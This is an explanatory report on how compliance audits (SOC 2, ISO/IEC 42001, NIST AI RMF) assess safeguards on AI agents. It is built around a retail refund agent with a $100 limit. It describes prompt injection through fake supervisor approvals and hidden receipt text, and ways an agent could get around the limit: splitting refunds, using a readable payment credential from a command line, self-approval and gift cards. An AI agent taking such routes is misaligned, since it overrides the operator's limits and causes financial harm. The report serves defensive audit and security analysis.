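# Compliance audits and misplaced safeguards in AI agents

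## What audits check and where an agent's safeguards can sit

A compliance audit is a check, usually by an outside firm, of whether an organization meets published criteria. Information security auditors spend much of their time on controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect harmful events. A locked server room is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Customers who cannot inspect a supplier's systems often ask for the audit result instead.

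AI agents make an old problem in auditing more pressing. A company can write a safeguard for an agent, switch it on and keep good records of it, even though the agent can still ignore it or reach the same result another way. People disagree about whether current audits would detect this, and the disagreement centers on fairly concrete details of how an agent works.

### From a request to an action

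An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as databases, payment services or a command line. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in a letter that the term still lacks a "rigorous, settled definition". In the request for comments that prompted the letter, NIST (2026) had described such systems as consisting of one or more generative models and "scaffolding software" that gives a model its tools. The software matters as much as the model here, because a model on its own only produces text.

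An online retailer might let its customer-service agent refund up to $100 without approval and require a human employee to approve any larger refund. A customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent's code (also called the harness, scaffolding or orchestrator) joins this message to the retailer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and sends both to the model. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names the refund tool, the order number and an amount of $60. The agent's code reads that text and runs the tool, a short program that sends a refund request to the payment service. The request includes a credential, a secret key that the payment service uses to identify the caller and look up what the caller may do. Only after this lookup, money leaves the retailer's account, which is the resource that the chain acts on.

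*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses a very similar retail agent to argue that the controls in this chain belong at the boundary between the model and its tools. The model cannot act on the outside world directly, so something else always has to run the tool.

In principle a safeguard can sit at any link. For the refund agent the layers are:

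- the model's instructions, meaning the system prompt;
- a filter on the model, such as a second model that reviews what the first one proposes;
- the code that runs the agent;
- the refund tool;
- the resource, including whatever limits the payment service attaches to a credential;
- the human approver.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the stack slightly differently, into models, system guardrails, harnesses and tools. It also distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones, and this distinction matters more than the exact layers. A deterministic control returns the same verdict every time it gets the same request, whatever anyone has written in the chat. Probabilistic controls, which include any that depend on a language model's judgment, are right most of the time.

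### One rule in four places

Suppose the retailer's security checklist contains the line "refund limit in place". The retailer could make that line true in at least four ways.

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "never refund more than $100 without approval." But the model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text, and AWS notes that language models do not reliably tell commands from data. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model text that it then treats as instructions. A customer might type that a supervisor has already approved $400 (direct injection), or attach a receipt with the same claim hidden in it (indirect injection). The model may also get the rule wrong without any attack. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, say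 that "the model is never the control" in guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

A second model could instead review every proposed refund and block those that break the rule. An attacker would then have to fool both models. That may not be much harder than fooling one if the reviewer reads the same conversation, because a convincing story about a supervisor can work on both. The Frontier Model Forum says classifiers of this general sort reduce attackers' success rates. It recommends using them to complement deterministic controls and advises against relying on detection alone.

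Next, the retailer's programmers could put the check in the refund tool itself, as a line of code that rejects any amount above $100 unless an approval is on record. No wording in the chat changes the outcome of that comparison. What defeats it is a way around:

- Four refunds of $100 on one $400 order all pass, unless the code also keeps a running total.
- If the developers gave the agent a command line as well, and the payment credential lies in a file that the agent can read, the agent can send a refund order straight to the payment service and never run the tool.
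- If the model itself fills in the field that records whether a human approved, the check rests on the model's word after all.

An approval needs to come from a source the model cannot alter. AWS illustrates the difference with a discount rule that takes the customer's tier from a signed login token, which the model cannot change, but takes the quantity ordered from the model's own request.

AWS would move the check out of the tool and into a gateway, a separate checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Its engineers grant that checks in tool code are more robust than prompts, but argue that they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools. AWS sells the gateway, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument does not depend on whose gateway it is. The protection covers, in the post's words, "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway", so it does not cover a command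 line that reaches the payment service another way. Cedar, the language AWS's customers use to write the gateway's rules, also excludes stateful operations, so a rule cannot keep track of earlier refunds and some other component would have to supply the running total.

A rule can be wrong even when a strong layer enforces it. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The mistake is harmless because it makes the rule stricter than required, but an auditor who checked only whether a limit exists would miss it.

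The remaining option is to limit the agent's credential at the payment service, if the service allows it. The service then rejects any refund above $100 that arrives with the agent's key, and the human approver uses a different key for larger sums. This also blocks refunds above the limit that the agent sends from the command line, because the service applies the limit wherever the request came from. The approach follows the principle of least privilege, which says that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. Security people have long applied this principle to employees and ordinary software, and for agents it also limits the damage when every other layer has failed. A credential limit can still fail. Small refunds can add up here too, the agent might find the approver's key, or the retailer might have given the agent a second tool that issues gift cards, which bypass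 the payment service.

The approver is also a layer, and the rule relies on that person for every large refund. The Frontier Model Forum worries that some users passively click through approval requests, which creates "the illusion of oversight".

An auditor who asks for proof of the refund limit could receive the text of a prompt, the settings of a reviewing model, a line of code or a screenshot from the payment service, depending on where the retailer put the limit. Each is genuine evidence for the same checklist item, but the protection ranges from a request the model may disregard to a block that holds even when the agent has gone wrong.

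### Four questions about a control

It helps to keep apart four things that someone might want to know about the refund limit.

- **Presence:** does the control exist, as shown by a policy, a setting or a log?
- **Suitability of design:** if it works as described, would it meet its objective?
- **Operating effectiveness:** did it work as described throughout a period?
- **Placement:** at which layer does it take effect, and does every route to the harmful action pass through it?

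Suitability of design and operating effectiveness are standard audit terms, found for example in the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) criteria used in SOC 2 audits. Auditors also check presence, though they usually describe it as whether the company has "implemented" a control. Placement is this report's own term for the issue that agents raise. A misplaced safeguard exists and runs, but at a layer where it cannot reliably stop the harm in question.

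A SOC 2 type 1 report is limited to the design of an organization's controls. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI systems, runs its evaluations. In the accountants' opinion, METR's controls were suitably designed on August 1, 2025, to meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The accountants gave no opinion on whether the controls did operate effectively. Such an opinion requires a type 2 report, which covers a period of time and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

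According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022), a control that is not adequate and suitably designed misses its objective even when people apply it properly. The refund limit in the system prompt is an example. Six months of logs without an unapproved refund above $100 would look like good operation, but the logs would look the same if no customer had yet tried to talk the agent into a larger sum.

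The same article defines adequacy as whether the controls together address all the relevant risks. Its example is a data center that needs fences, gates, guards and cameras outside, and doors and locks inside. The protection is inadequate if a necessary piece is missing and nothing compensates for it. Adequacy is the established idea closest to placement, and it shows that auditors have given some thought to unguarded ways in.

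Auditors' conclusions depend on how much of the system they examine. If the agent can also use the command line and read the payment credential, it can move money without passing the check in the tool's code. Even if that check has rejected every oversized request made through the tool for a year, an auditor who considers every way the agent can move money will find the design unsuitable, while one who considers only the tool will find it sound. The broader audit treats the check's placement as part of suitability of design. The two standard terms don't rule out this broader view, but they don't show how often auditors take it.

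### Attestation, certification and voluntary frameworks

When companies discuss compliance, the documents they mention most often are attestations, certifications and voluntary frameworks. An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on a company's statements about its controls. A certification is a certification body's decision that an organization or product meets a standard, and the standard must be written as requirements. ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, offers guidance and, as the American National Standards Institute (2010) put it, "specifically does not contain requirements" for an audit to test. An organization may likewise follow a voluntary framework, in whole or in part, without anyone ruling on the result.

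SOC 2 is an attestation in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against the AICPA's criteria and issues a report with its opinion. Any service company can commission one, though arc42's *SOC 2* points out that the company receives a report, not a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, the processes the organization uses to govern its AI work. Companies can have external certification bodies audit and certify that system, but ISO does not issue certificates itself.

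NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as voluntary guidance in January 2023 and, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, is now revising it. A company can assess its own practice against the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) or hire someone to do so, but NIST does not offer a certificate for passing.

### Five views and two disputed questions

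People still disagree about what an audit of an agent should examine. Some think SOC 2 needs no change, because an auditor who judges design properly will already fault a limit that the agent can bypass. Supporters of management standards favor ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, under which an organization has to keep finding and correcting such weaknesses itself. Others would add agent-specific controls to the lists that companies and auditors use. Another group would certify the agent itself through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it break its rules. Still others want auditors to trace each safeguard to the point where it takes effect and check every route to the action it restricts.

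The choice among them depends largely on two disputed questions: whether a safeguard such as the refund limit belongs in one particular layer, and whether passing an audit shows that a system is secure.

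## The case that SOC 2 already covers badly placed safeguards

SOC 2 auditors already assess whether controls are suitably designed to meet their objectives, and the argument that would require the least change is based on this. A refund limit that a customer can talk the agent out of would not meet its objective, so an auditor who understands the agent should reject it under the existing criteria. On this view, if the limit gets a clean report anyway, the problem is the audit rather than the criteria.

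In the Journal of Accountancy's February 2026 article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, four members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group made a similar argument about controls in general. They worry about the dozens of software vendors that now sell tools for preparing a SOC 2 report, sometimes promising that the job will take weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some send their customers to accounting firms, often small ones, that will. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a source are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Sean Linton, who chairs the group, suggested that readers ask whether the report fits the particular system and whether the tests suit the controls. An auditor who took those questions seriously for a refund agent would soon ask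 what happens when the model ignores its instructions.

KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) comes closer to the problem of placement. It warns that automated compliance tools may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it works against the organization's own risks. In one example, a tool finds that encryption is "enabled" on the databases it monitors, but someone still has to establish that it monitors all the relevant ones. The same problem arises when a tool reports that the refund check is on and nobody has looked for other ways to issue a refund.

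Neither publication discusses AI agents, so applying their points about databases to refund agents is an inference, though a small one. The Working Group members and KPMG also have a commercial reason to favor thorough and expensive audits, and they give no figures for how many reports are bad. Still, the AICPA took the complaint seriously enough to alert the accountants who review other firms' work, as the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports.

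### Design deficiencies and reasonable assurance

The AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors supports the argument fairly directly. Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*, a page from a catalog of compliance requirements, reproduces extracts from the 2018 and 2022 editions. Under the 2022 edition, a design deficiency exists when a risk to the company's commitments "is not sufficiently mitigated by one or more properly designed controls". The guide counts a deficiency in operation as a separate finding.

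The definition starts from the risk, here that money leaves without approval, so it supports an auditor who looks beyond the refund tool. Under the guide, two or more controls may also be suitably designed only when they operate together, and the auditor then evaluates them together. The check in the refund tool would then pass only if another control kept the payment credential out of the agent's reach. These existing terms cover most of what placement means.

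The argument is weakest on the standard of proof. Suitably designed controls must provide "reasonable assurance" that a company will meet its commitments, but the criteria don't specify an error rate. A company could defend its system prompt by pointing out that the model follows the refund rule in 999 of 1,000 cases. Many human clerks do worse, and auditors accept controls that depend on them.

The comparison is plausible, but it leaves out what an attacker can do. A tired clerk makes mistakes more or less at random, whereas a customer who finds a sentence that works on the model can reuse it and tell other people about it. The failure rate over a quiet six months is therefore a poor guide to the next six. An auditor could reasonably reject the prompt rule on these grounds, but would have to win that argument against a paying client, because the definition of suitable design does not settle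 the matter alone.

### The examination, step by step

SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to other organizations, so a retailer that built its own refund agent might have no reason to commission a report on it. Suppose instead that a software company runs the agent for the retailer, and its contract promises that no refund above $100 will go out without approval from one of the retailer's employees.

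Much depends on what the company promised. According to the AICPA, the objectives in a SOC 2 examination are the company's commitments to its customers and its system requirements, which describe how the system should function to meet those commitments, the relevant laws and any industry guidelines. If the contract promised only that the agent "supports refund limits", a sentence in the system prompt might be enough to keep that promise.

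The software company's management first writes a description of the system and its controls, and must also assert in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, objects that the audited company draws the boundary of the system, picks the auditor and decides how its controls address each criterion. The company could describe the refund tool and leave the command line outside the boundary. A customer can read the description and ask what the company excluded, as Zeltser recommends, but the customer has to know that an agent might have a command line.

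Some of the layers also belong to other organizations. For instance, the payment service enforces the limit on the agent's credential. Management may choose the "carve-out" method, which leaves a supplier's own controls out of the examination. In that case, the extracts that Unified Compliance reproduces direct the auditor to consider whether the types of control expected at the supplier would work in combination with the company's own, and to look at how the company monitors its suppliers. The auditor may therefore assume, without a direct test, that the payment service rejects $101. The human approver also works outside the company, for the retailer, so the report would normally list the approval among the controls that customers must operate themselves.

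Next the auditor evaluates the design of the controls and checks that the company has implemented them. If the description includes a control that does not exist, the 2018 guide allows the auditor to ask management to delete it. The auditor gains much of their understanding from a walk-through, in which they follow a transaction from beginning to end. The guide suggests asking about times when a control did not operate as designed, and about how the process varies between types of transaction. In a good walk-through of the refund agent, the auditor would follow a $400 request, then ask about gift cards, several small refunds on one order and anything else that moves money.

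A type 1 examination ends there, but in a type 2 examination the auditor also tests how the controls operated. A SOC 3 report is a public summary that gives an opinion on their operation but omits the details of the tests. A customer who wants to know how the auditor checked the refund limit needs the type 2 report.

Auditors gather evidence in four main ways. The easiest is inquiry, which means asking people. An engineer might say, for example, that the agent cannot refund more than $100. Observation means watching someone work, such as an employee handling an approval request. Inspection means examining documents, settings and records, including the system prompt and the payment history. Reperformance means independently repeating the control. To check the refund limit, the auditor could submit a $101 refund in a test copy of the system and see whether the payment goes through.

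Only some of these methods can expose a misplaced limit. An engineer who is asked about the limit may honestly believe that it works, and inspecting the prompt confirms only that the rule is there. Reperformance can show that the rule fails if the auditor tries more than one route. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that auditors may rely too heavily on inquiry in rushed reports, taking the client's word for things that need more work. KPMG tells readers of reports based mostly on inquiry to challenge how the auditor established that the control was effective.

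### The access and change criteria

The auditor judges the controls against the 2017 Trust Services Criteria. Each criterion comes with points of focus, which are characteristics for management and the auditor to consider. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that the revision did not change the criteria themselves.

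The access criteria apply fairly easily to an agent. Criterion CC6.1 requires "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures over protected information assets", where logical access means access through software rather than physical entry. In the 2020 text, a point of focus applies identification and authentication to software as well as people, so it would cover an agent that holds a payment credential. Under CC6.3, a company grants and removes access "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". Segregation of duties means that no single person, or in this case program, should control every step of a sensitive transaction. An agent that can both request a $400 refund and fill in the field that records its approval violates this principle.

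CC8.1 describes a company that "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. In ordinary software, the changes that matter are mostly edits to code and settings, but rewording an agent's system prompt, adding a tool or switching to a new version of the model can also change what the refund limit achieves. If an auditor found that the software company let anyone edit the prompt without review, the auditor would have good grounds for reporting a deficiency.

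The SOC 2 category that best fits an unapproved refund may be processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Its criterion PI1.3 calls for policies and procedures over system processing. A company can instead commission a report on security alone. That report would still cover the refund limit, because the AICPA describes security controls as ones that "prevent or detect the breakdown and circumvention of segregation of duties", among other things. Sending a refund without using the refund tool can fairly be called circumvention.

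So the text gives a competent auditor enough to work with, but it also leaves a careless one a lot of freedom. CC5.1 has a point of focus called "Considers at What Level Activities Are Applied", which refers to levels of the organization, not layers of software. Another point of focus mentions penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as one of several ways for management to evaluate its controls. Auditors don't have to check either one, because use of the criteria, in the AICPA's words, "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* likewise advises the company and its auditor to determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

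### How the wording of a control fixes the test

After accepting a control as suitably designed, the auditor tests whether it operates as the company worded it. The software company could word its refund limit in several ways, and each would lead to a different test.

| The company's wording | A natural test | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "We instruct the agent to obtain approval for refunds above $100." | Read the system prompt and its history of changes | The instruction was in the prompt |
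| "Refunds above $100 require approval." | Pick some refunds above $100 and look for the approvals | Those refunds had approvals |
| "The refund tool rejects amounts above $100 without an approval." | Submit $101 through the tool, then check for changes to the code | The limit holds for refunds that go through the tool |
| "The payment service rejects amounts above $100 sent with the agent's credential." | Submit $101 with that credential, through the tool and from the command line | The limit holds on both routes, for single refunds |

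The dangerous wording is the one that describes an instruction to the agent. The agent could break the rule every day of the audit period, and the control would still have operated as worded because the company gave the instruction. An auditor could truthfully report no exceptions.

Defenders of SOC 2 would answer that an auditor should send that wording back before any testing starts. Auditors seem to be growing less tolerant of vague controls. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* predicts deeper testing and says that phrases such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer suffice. The article is about AI systems that find flaws in software, but its advice to write more specific controls would help a company with a refund agent just as much.

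### What a sample of 25 can find

Suppose the auditor accepts the prompt rule and tests it. Over the audit period, customers make 10,000 requests for refunds above $100. The agent pays 1 in every 1,000 without approval, which makes about 10 bad refunds. The auditor picks 25 requests at random and checks how the agent handled each.

Any one request has a 0.999 chance of being sound, so the chance that all 25 are sound is

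0.999²⁵ ≈ 0.975.

The auditor would miss all 10 failures about 97.5% of the time. (Accounting for the auditor never drawing the same request twice barely changes this figure.) To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to draw about 2,600 requests. Even if a rule failed in one request out of ten, a sample of 25 would contain no failures about 7% of the time.

The auditor doesn't need to sample for this kind of failure, because the payment service records every refund. The auditor can match every refund above $100 against the approvals and find all 10. Software does this quickly, which is a point in favor of the tools that the Working Group members complain about. But the auditor has to start from the payment service's records, because the refund tool's log would not contain a refund sent from the command line. Four refunds of $100 on one order would turn up only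 if the auditor also added up refunds by order.

A check in code calls for a different kind of evidence. The comparison gives the same answer every time, so a test at $100 and another at $101 show nearly everything about how the tool applies the limit that day. They don't show whether the code was the same on other days. KPMG warns of a "test of one" fallacy, in which a single test stands in for a whole period. Its paper also describes branch protection, a setting that can block unreviewed changes to a company's code. An auditor with a checklist may only verify that the setting is on, but a more thorough one knows that people can turn it off and looks for monitoring that would reveal this.

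How much an auditor can learn from testing a limit depends largely on whether the company puts it in code or in a prompt. With good evidence about changes, a couple of tests can be enough for a limit in code, but they are never enough for one in a prompt, because the model can refuse a request today and grant the same request tomorrow even if nobody has changed anything.

This arithmetic partly supports the defenders of SOC 2. They say the auditor should catch a misplaced control at the design stage, and the small chance of exposing it later is a good reason to be strict there. But it also means the usual tests of operation are unlikely to reveal the mistake if the auditor misjudges the design.

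### The lack of AI-specific criteria

The AICPA has issued no SOC 2 criteria specific to AI, so critics can fairly object that two clean reports may rest on different tests. One auditor might read the system prompt and interview an engineer, while another tries to send $101 from the command line, and both could give the same opinion. A careful reader could spot the difference in type 2 reports, which list the tests, but a customer who only asks whether the supplier has a SOC 2 report would miss it.

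The reply is that broad criteria adapt. A comment letter published by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, calls the Trust Services Criteria "outcome-based" because they describe what controls should achieve and leave the means to the company. The least-privilege requirement in CC6.3, for example, covers agents without being rewritten. The AICPA can also adjust the points of focus as technology changes, as it did in 2022. The criteria stayed the same in that revision, but EY still told companies in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that they might have to change their controls and disclosures.

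This seems right about what the criteria can cover, but it does less to answer the worry about consistency. Broader criteria leave more to the individual auditor's judgment, and the Working Group members say that pressure on price and speed is weakening that judgment. Linton told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". If that description is accurate, it gives reason to doubt that auditors will work out for themselves, client by client, how a refund agent might get around its limit.

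The AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria. Its *Audit & Assurance* page dates the proposed update to October 28, 2026. The Working Group is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for management's description of the system. According to a KPMG webcast announcement, the revised Trust Services Criteria are expected to be more streamlined and to cover emerging technologies such as AI. That could answer the complaint that SOC 2 ignores AI, but shorter criteria might leave even more to the auditor's judgment.

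In October 2026, the AICPA also announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The two organizations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The offering suggests that the AICPA sees a demand for assurance about agents that an ordinary SOC 2 report does not meet, though it is hardly a rejection of the existing criteria, since it still includes SOC 2.

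## The case for management standards: ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF

If a company gives its refund agent a gift-card tool the month after a SOC 2 examination, nobody from outside may look at the tool until the next examination. Supporters of management standards think only the people who run the agent can notice such a change in time, so an audit should establish that those people are required to look for such changes and that they act on what they find.

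DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, a white paper from a large certification body, calls it impossible to predict all outcomes when designing an AI system. The case for management standards starts from this problem, because any fixed list of safeguards is based on the systems its writers had seen. A rule that payment checks belong in the refund tool would have looked sensible until developers began giving agents a command line, which can let them bypass that tool. A management standard can instead require an organization to identify what could go wrong, choose controls, check that they work, fix the ones that don't, and repeat the process when the system changes.

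The case for management standards is arguably stronger for agents than it was for older software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is mostly critical of what these standards measure, but it points out that an agent's risks shift whenever its model, tools or credentials change. An agent can therefore move outside its bounds "without any explicit institutional decision". An auditor who checks a fixed list once a year would be slow to notice.

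On this view, a misplaced refund limit is a failure of the organization's process, and a working process gives the organization several chances to find it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's other management standards:

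- **Clause 4, context:** the organization decides what its AI management system covers and writes this scope down.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the organization assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them and assesses how its systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse.
- **Clause 7, support:** it provides resources, competent staff and controlled documents.
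- **Clause 8, operation:** it puts the chosen controls into practice, monitors their effectiveness and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it measures results, conducts internal audits and has top management review the system.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects failures and removes their causes.

Annex A adds a reference list of 38 controls under nine headings, which run from AI policies to relationships with suppliers and customers. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by an auditor at the certification body Schellman, also gives 38, but other sources differ. The compliance vendor Bastion counts 39, and *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer*, from the training company GSDC, gives 37.

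Most of these controls concern processes and documents. For instance, an organization should document the data its AI systems use, set up a way for people to report concerns, and decide when to keep event logs. None of the 38 controls caps what a system may spend or restricts its credentials.

An organization doesn't have to adopt them all, either. Under clause 6.1.3 it determines which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked any, and adds others where necessary. It then lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability and justifies what it included and excluded. The refund limit would be one of the additions. The company could design it from scratch or borrow from a source such as NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

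The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and its examples include policies and practices, so a sentence in a system prompt would qualify. A note to the definition warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", which comes close to describing a misplaced safeguard. The question is whether the clauses that follow would lead anyone to find one.

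### Where the process could catch the refund limit

Suppose the software company that runs the agent for the retailer has put the $100 limit in the system prompt. The agent can also use a command line and read the payment credential.

The risk assessment is the first chance to catch the mistake. The company has to consider what would happen if money left without approval, and how likely that realistically is. A good team would list all the ways the agent can move money. The separate impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, including obvious cases such as a customer inventing a supervisor's approval.

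Annex B, which gives guidance on the Annex A controls, suggests documenting a system's resources with data flow or architecture diagrams. A diagram that showed the command line, the credential file and the payment service would reveal the bypass. The guidance on "tooling resources" is less helpful. Its examples are mostly tools for building and running models, such as data conditioning and optimization methods, so a company could follow it carefully and never list the refund tool.

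Next, the company decides how to treat the risk, and designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. This is a strength of the standard, because somebody with authority has to approve relying on a prompt. But the company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Managers who hear only that the model follows the rule 999 times in 1,000 may approve the plan in good faith. Better-informed managers might decide that a few bad refunds cost less than rebuilding the agent, and the standard allows this, within the law and the company's contracts.

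The best chance is probably clause 8.3, which requires the company to verify that its risk treatment is effective. An engineer who sends a $101 refund from the command line will see within a minute that it is not. Annex B's guidance on monitoring mentions the "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data", which could describe a test with a doctored receipt. But the standard does not specify how hard the company must try to break its own limit.

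If all of this fails and a $400 refund still goes out, clause 10.2 applies. The company must determine the cause and whether "similar nonconformities exist or can potentially occur". An engineer who follows that wording closely will check the prompt, then whether the agent could cause the same loss through the command line, repeated small refunds or gift cards. This clause comes closer than any other to requiring a check of every route to the harm, but it applies only after someone notices a failure.

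At each step, an auditor could also accept evidence that the process ran and never learn whether the limit holds.

| Step | What would expose the misplaced limit | What might satisfy an auditor who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | A list of every way the agent can move money | A register entry for "unauthorized refund" with a rating and an owner |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | A discussion of whether a prompt can enforce the limit | A statement of applicability that includes "refund limit", with a manager's approval |
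| Verification (8.3) | A $101 request through the tool and another from the command line | A report that the agent declined 50 ordinary requests for large refunds |
| Internal audit (9.2) | An auditor from another team who traces a refund from the chat to the payment | A report that the team followed its procedures |
| Corrective action (10.2) | A search for other routes after the first bad refund | A closed ticket that shows a reworded prompt |

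In the standard's defense, the right-hand column partly describes bad auditing. Clauses 8.1 and 8.3 are about effectiveness, so an auditor is entitled to ask why 50 polite requests count as a test. But somebody has to think of that question, and the standard has only moved that task from the outside auditor to the company's own staff, who know the agent better but have less reason to want bad news about it.

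### The certification audit

Sigman describes certification as a two-stage process. In stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reviews the management system's design and documents to see whether the organization is ready. In stage 2, which typically lasts one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes at work and collects evidence that the organization has implemented both the management system and the Annex A controls that support it.

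A certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of Annex A controls. Full recertification follows in the fourth year. The refund limit isn't an Annex A control, so a surveillance auditor might find it only when reviewing operations under clause 8.

The quality of these audits depends on who performs them. Sigman advises companies to choose an accredited certification body, meaning one that an accreditation body has checked, partly by watching it conduct an audit. The newer standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. It covers initial, surveillance and recertification audits, and according to the standards seller iTeh,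 it has annexes on how to calculate audit time and what a certificate should look like. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that specific competence criteria are needed because this certification market is new.

Better-qualified auditors should help, because someone who understands agents is more likely to ask about the command line. But under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor still certifies the organization's management system. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, states that a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before its business is fully operational, provided it can show that suitable procedures, policies and governance structures are in place. Such a company might be certified before it has issued any refunds.

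### What the CMiC certificate covers

The organization also chooses the scope. The AIQI Consortium says the scope can be a single department, and it can also be a single product. CMiC (2026), which makes business software for construction firms, announced in a September 1 press release that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The system covers AL, a chatbot for analytics and reporting on CMiC's NEXUS platform.

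The same release describes other AI on that platform, including agents that reconcile accounts, match purchase orders and assign cost codes, but does not name them as part of the certified scope. Eight days later, CMiC (2026) announced more agents for NEXUS. One creates job budgets from a conversation, and another creates cost transactions and shows how they affect budgets and forecasts. That announcement does not mention the certificate.

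CMiC did nothing improper. The standard lets an organization set the scope of its own certification, CMiC stated that scope plainly in its first release, and it is reasonable to certify one product first and add others later. But the release's headline connects the certificate with the "rigor" behind the whole platform. A hurried buyer could easily assume that the certificate extends to the agents that change financial records, when the public description indicates that it covers only the part of NEXUS that answers questions.

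The refund company could likewise certify the management system for a chatbot that tells customers when their parcels will arrive, leave out the refund agent, and truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Buyers can protect themselves by comparing the scope on the certificate with the list of things the product can do.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The NIST AI RMF rests on the same idea as ISO/IEC 42001. NIST is revising version 1.0, which was still the reference when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, preprint, October 2026) surveyed the world's AI rules.

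An organization sets its policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance under the Govern function. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It tests and tracks those risks under Measure, then decides what to do about them and prepares for failures under Manage. Each function has numbered subcategories that each briefly describe a desired outcome.

Several subcategories of the NIST AI RMF deal with testing. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that make testing possible and help people identify incidents. Under Measure 2.3, the organization demonstrates a system's performance in conditions similar to deployment. Measure 2.6 covers safety, and Measure 2.7 covers security and resilience. Measure 1.3 involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. They may be more likely to question a refund prompt than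 the person who wrote it.

Map 4.2 offers an early chance to catch the refund agent's misplaced safeguard. It calls for identifying the internal risk controls for each component, including components from other companies. A team that did this would have to name the model as the component that enforces the $100 limit, which should raise concern. If nobody objected, a security test under Measure 2.7 could still expose the problem.

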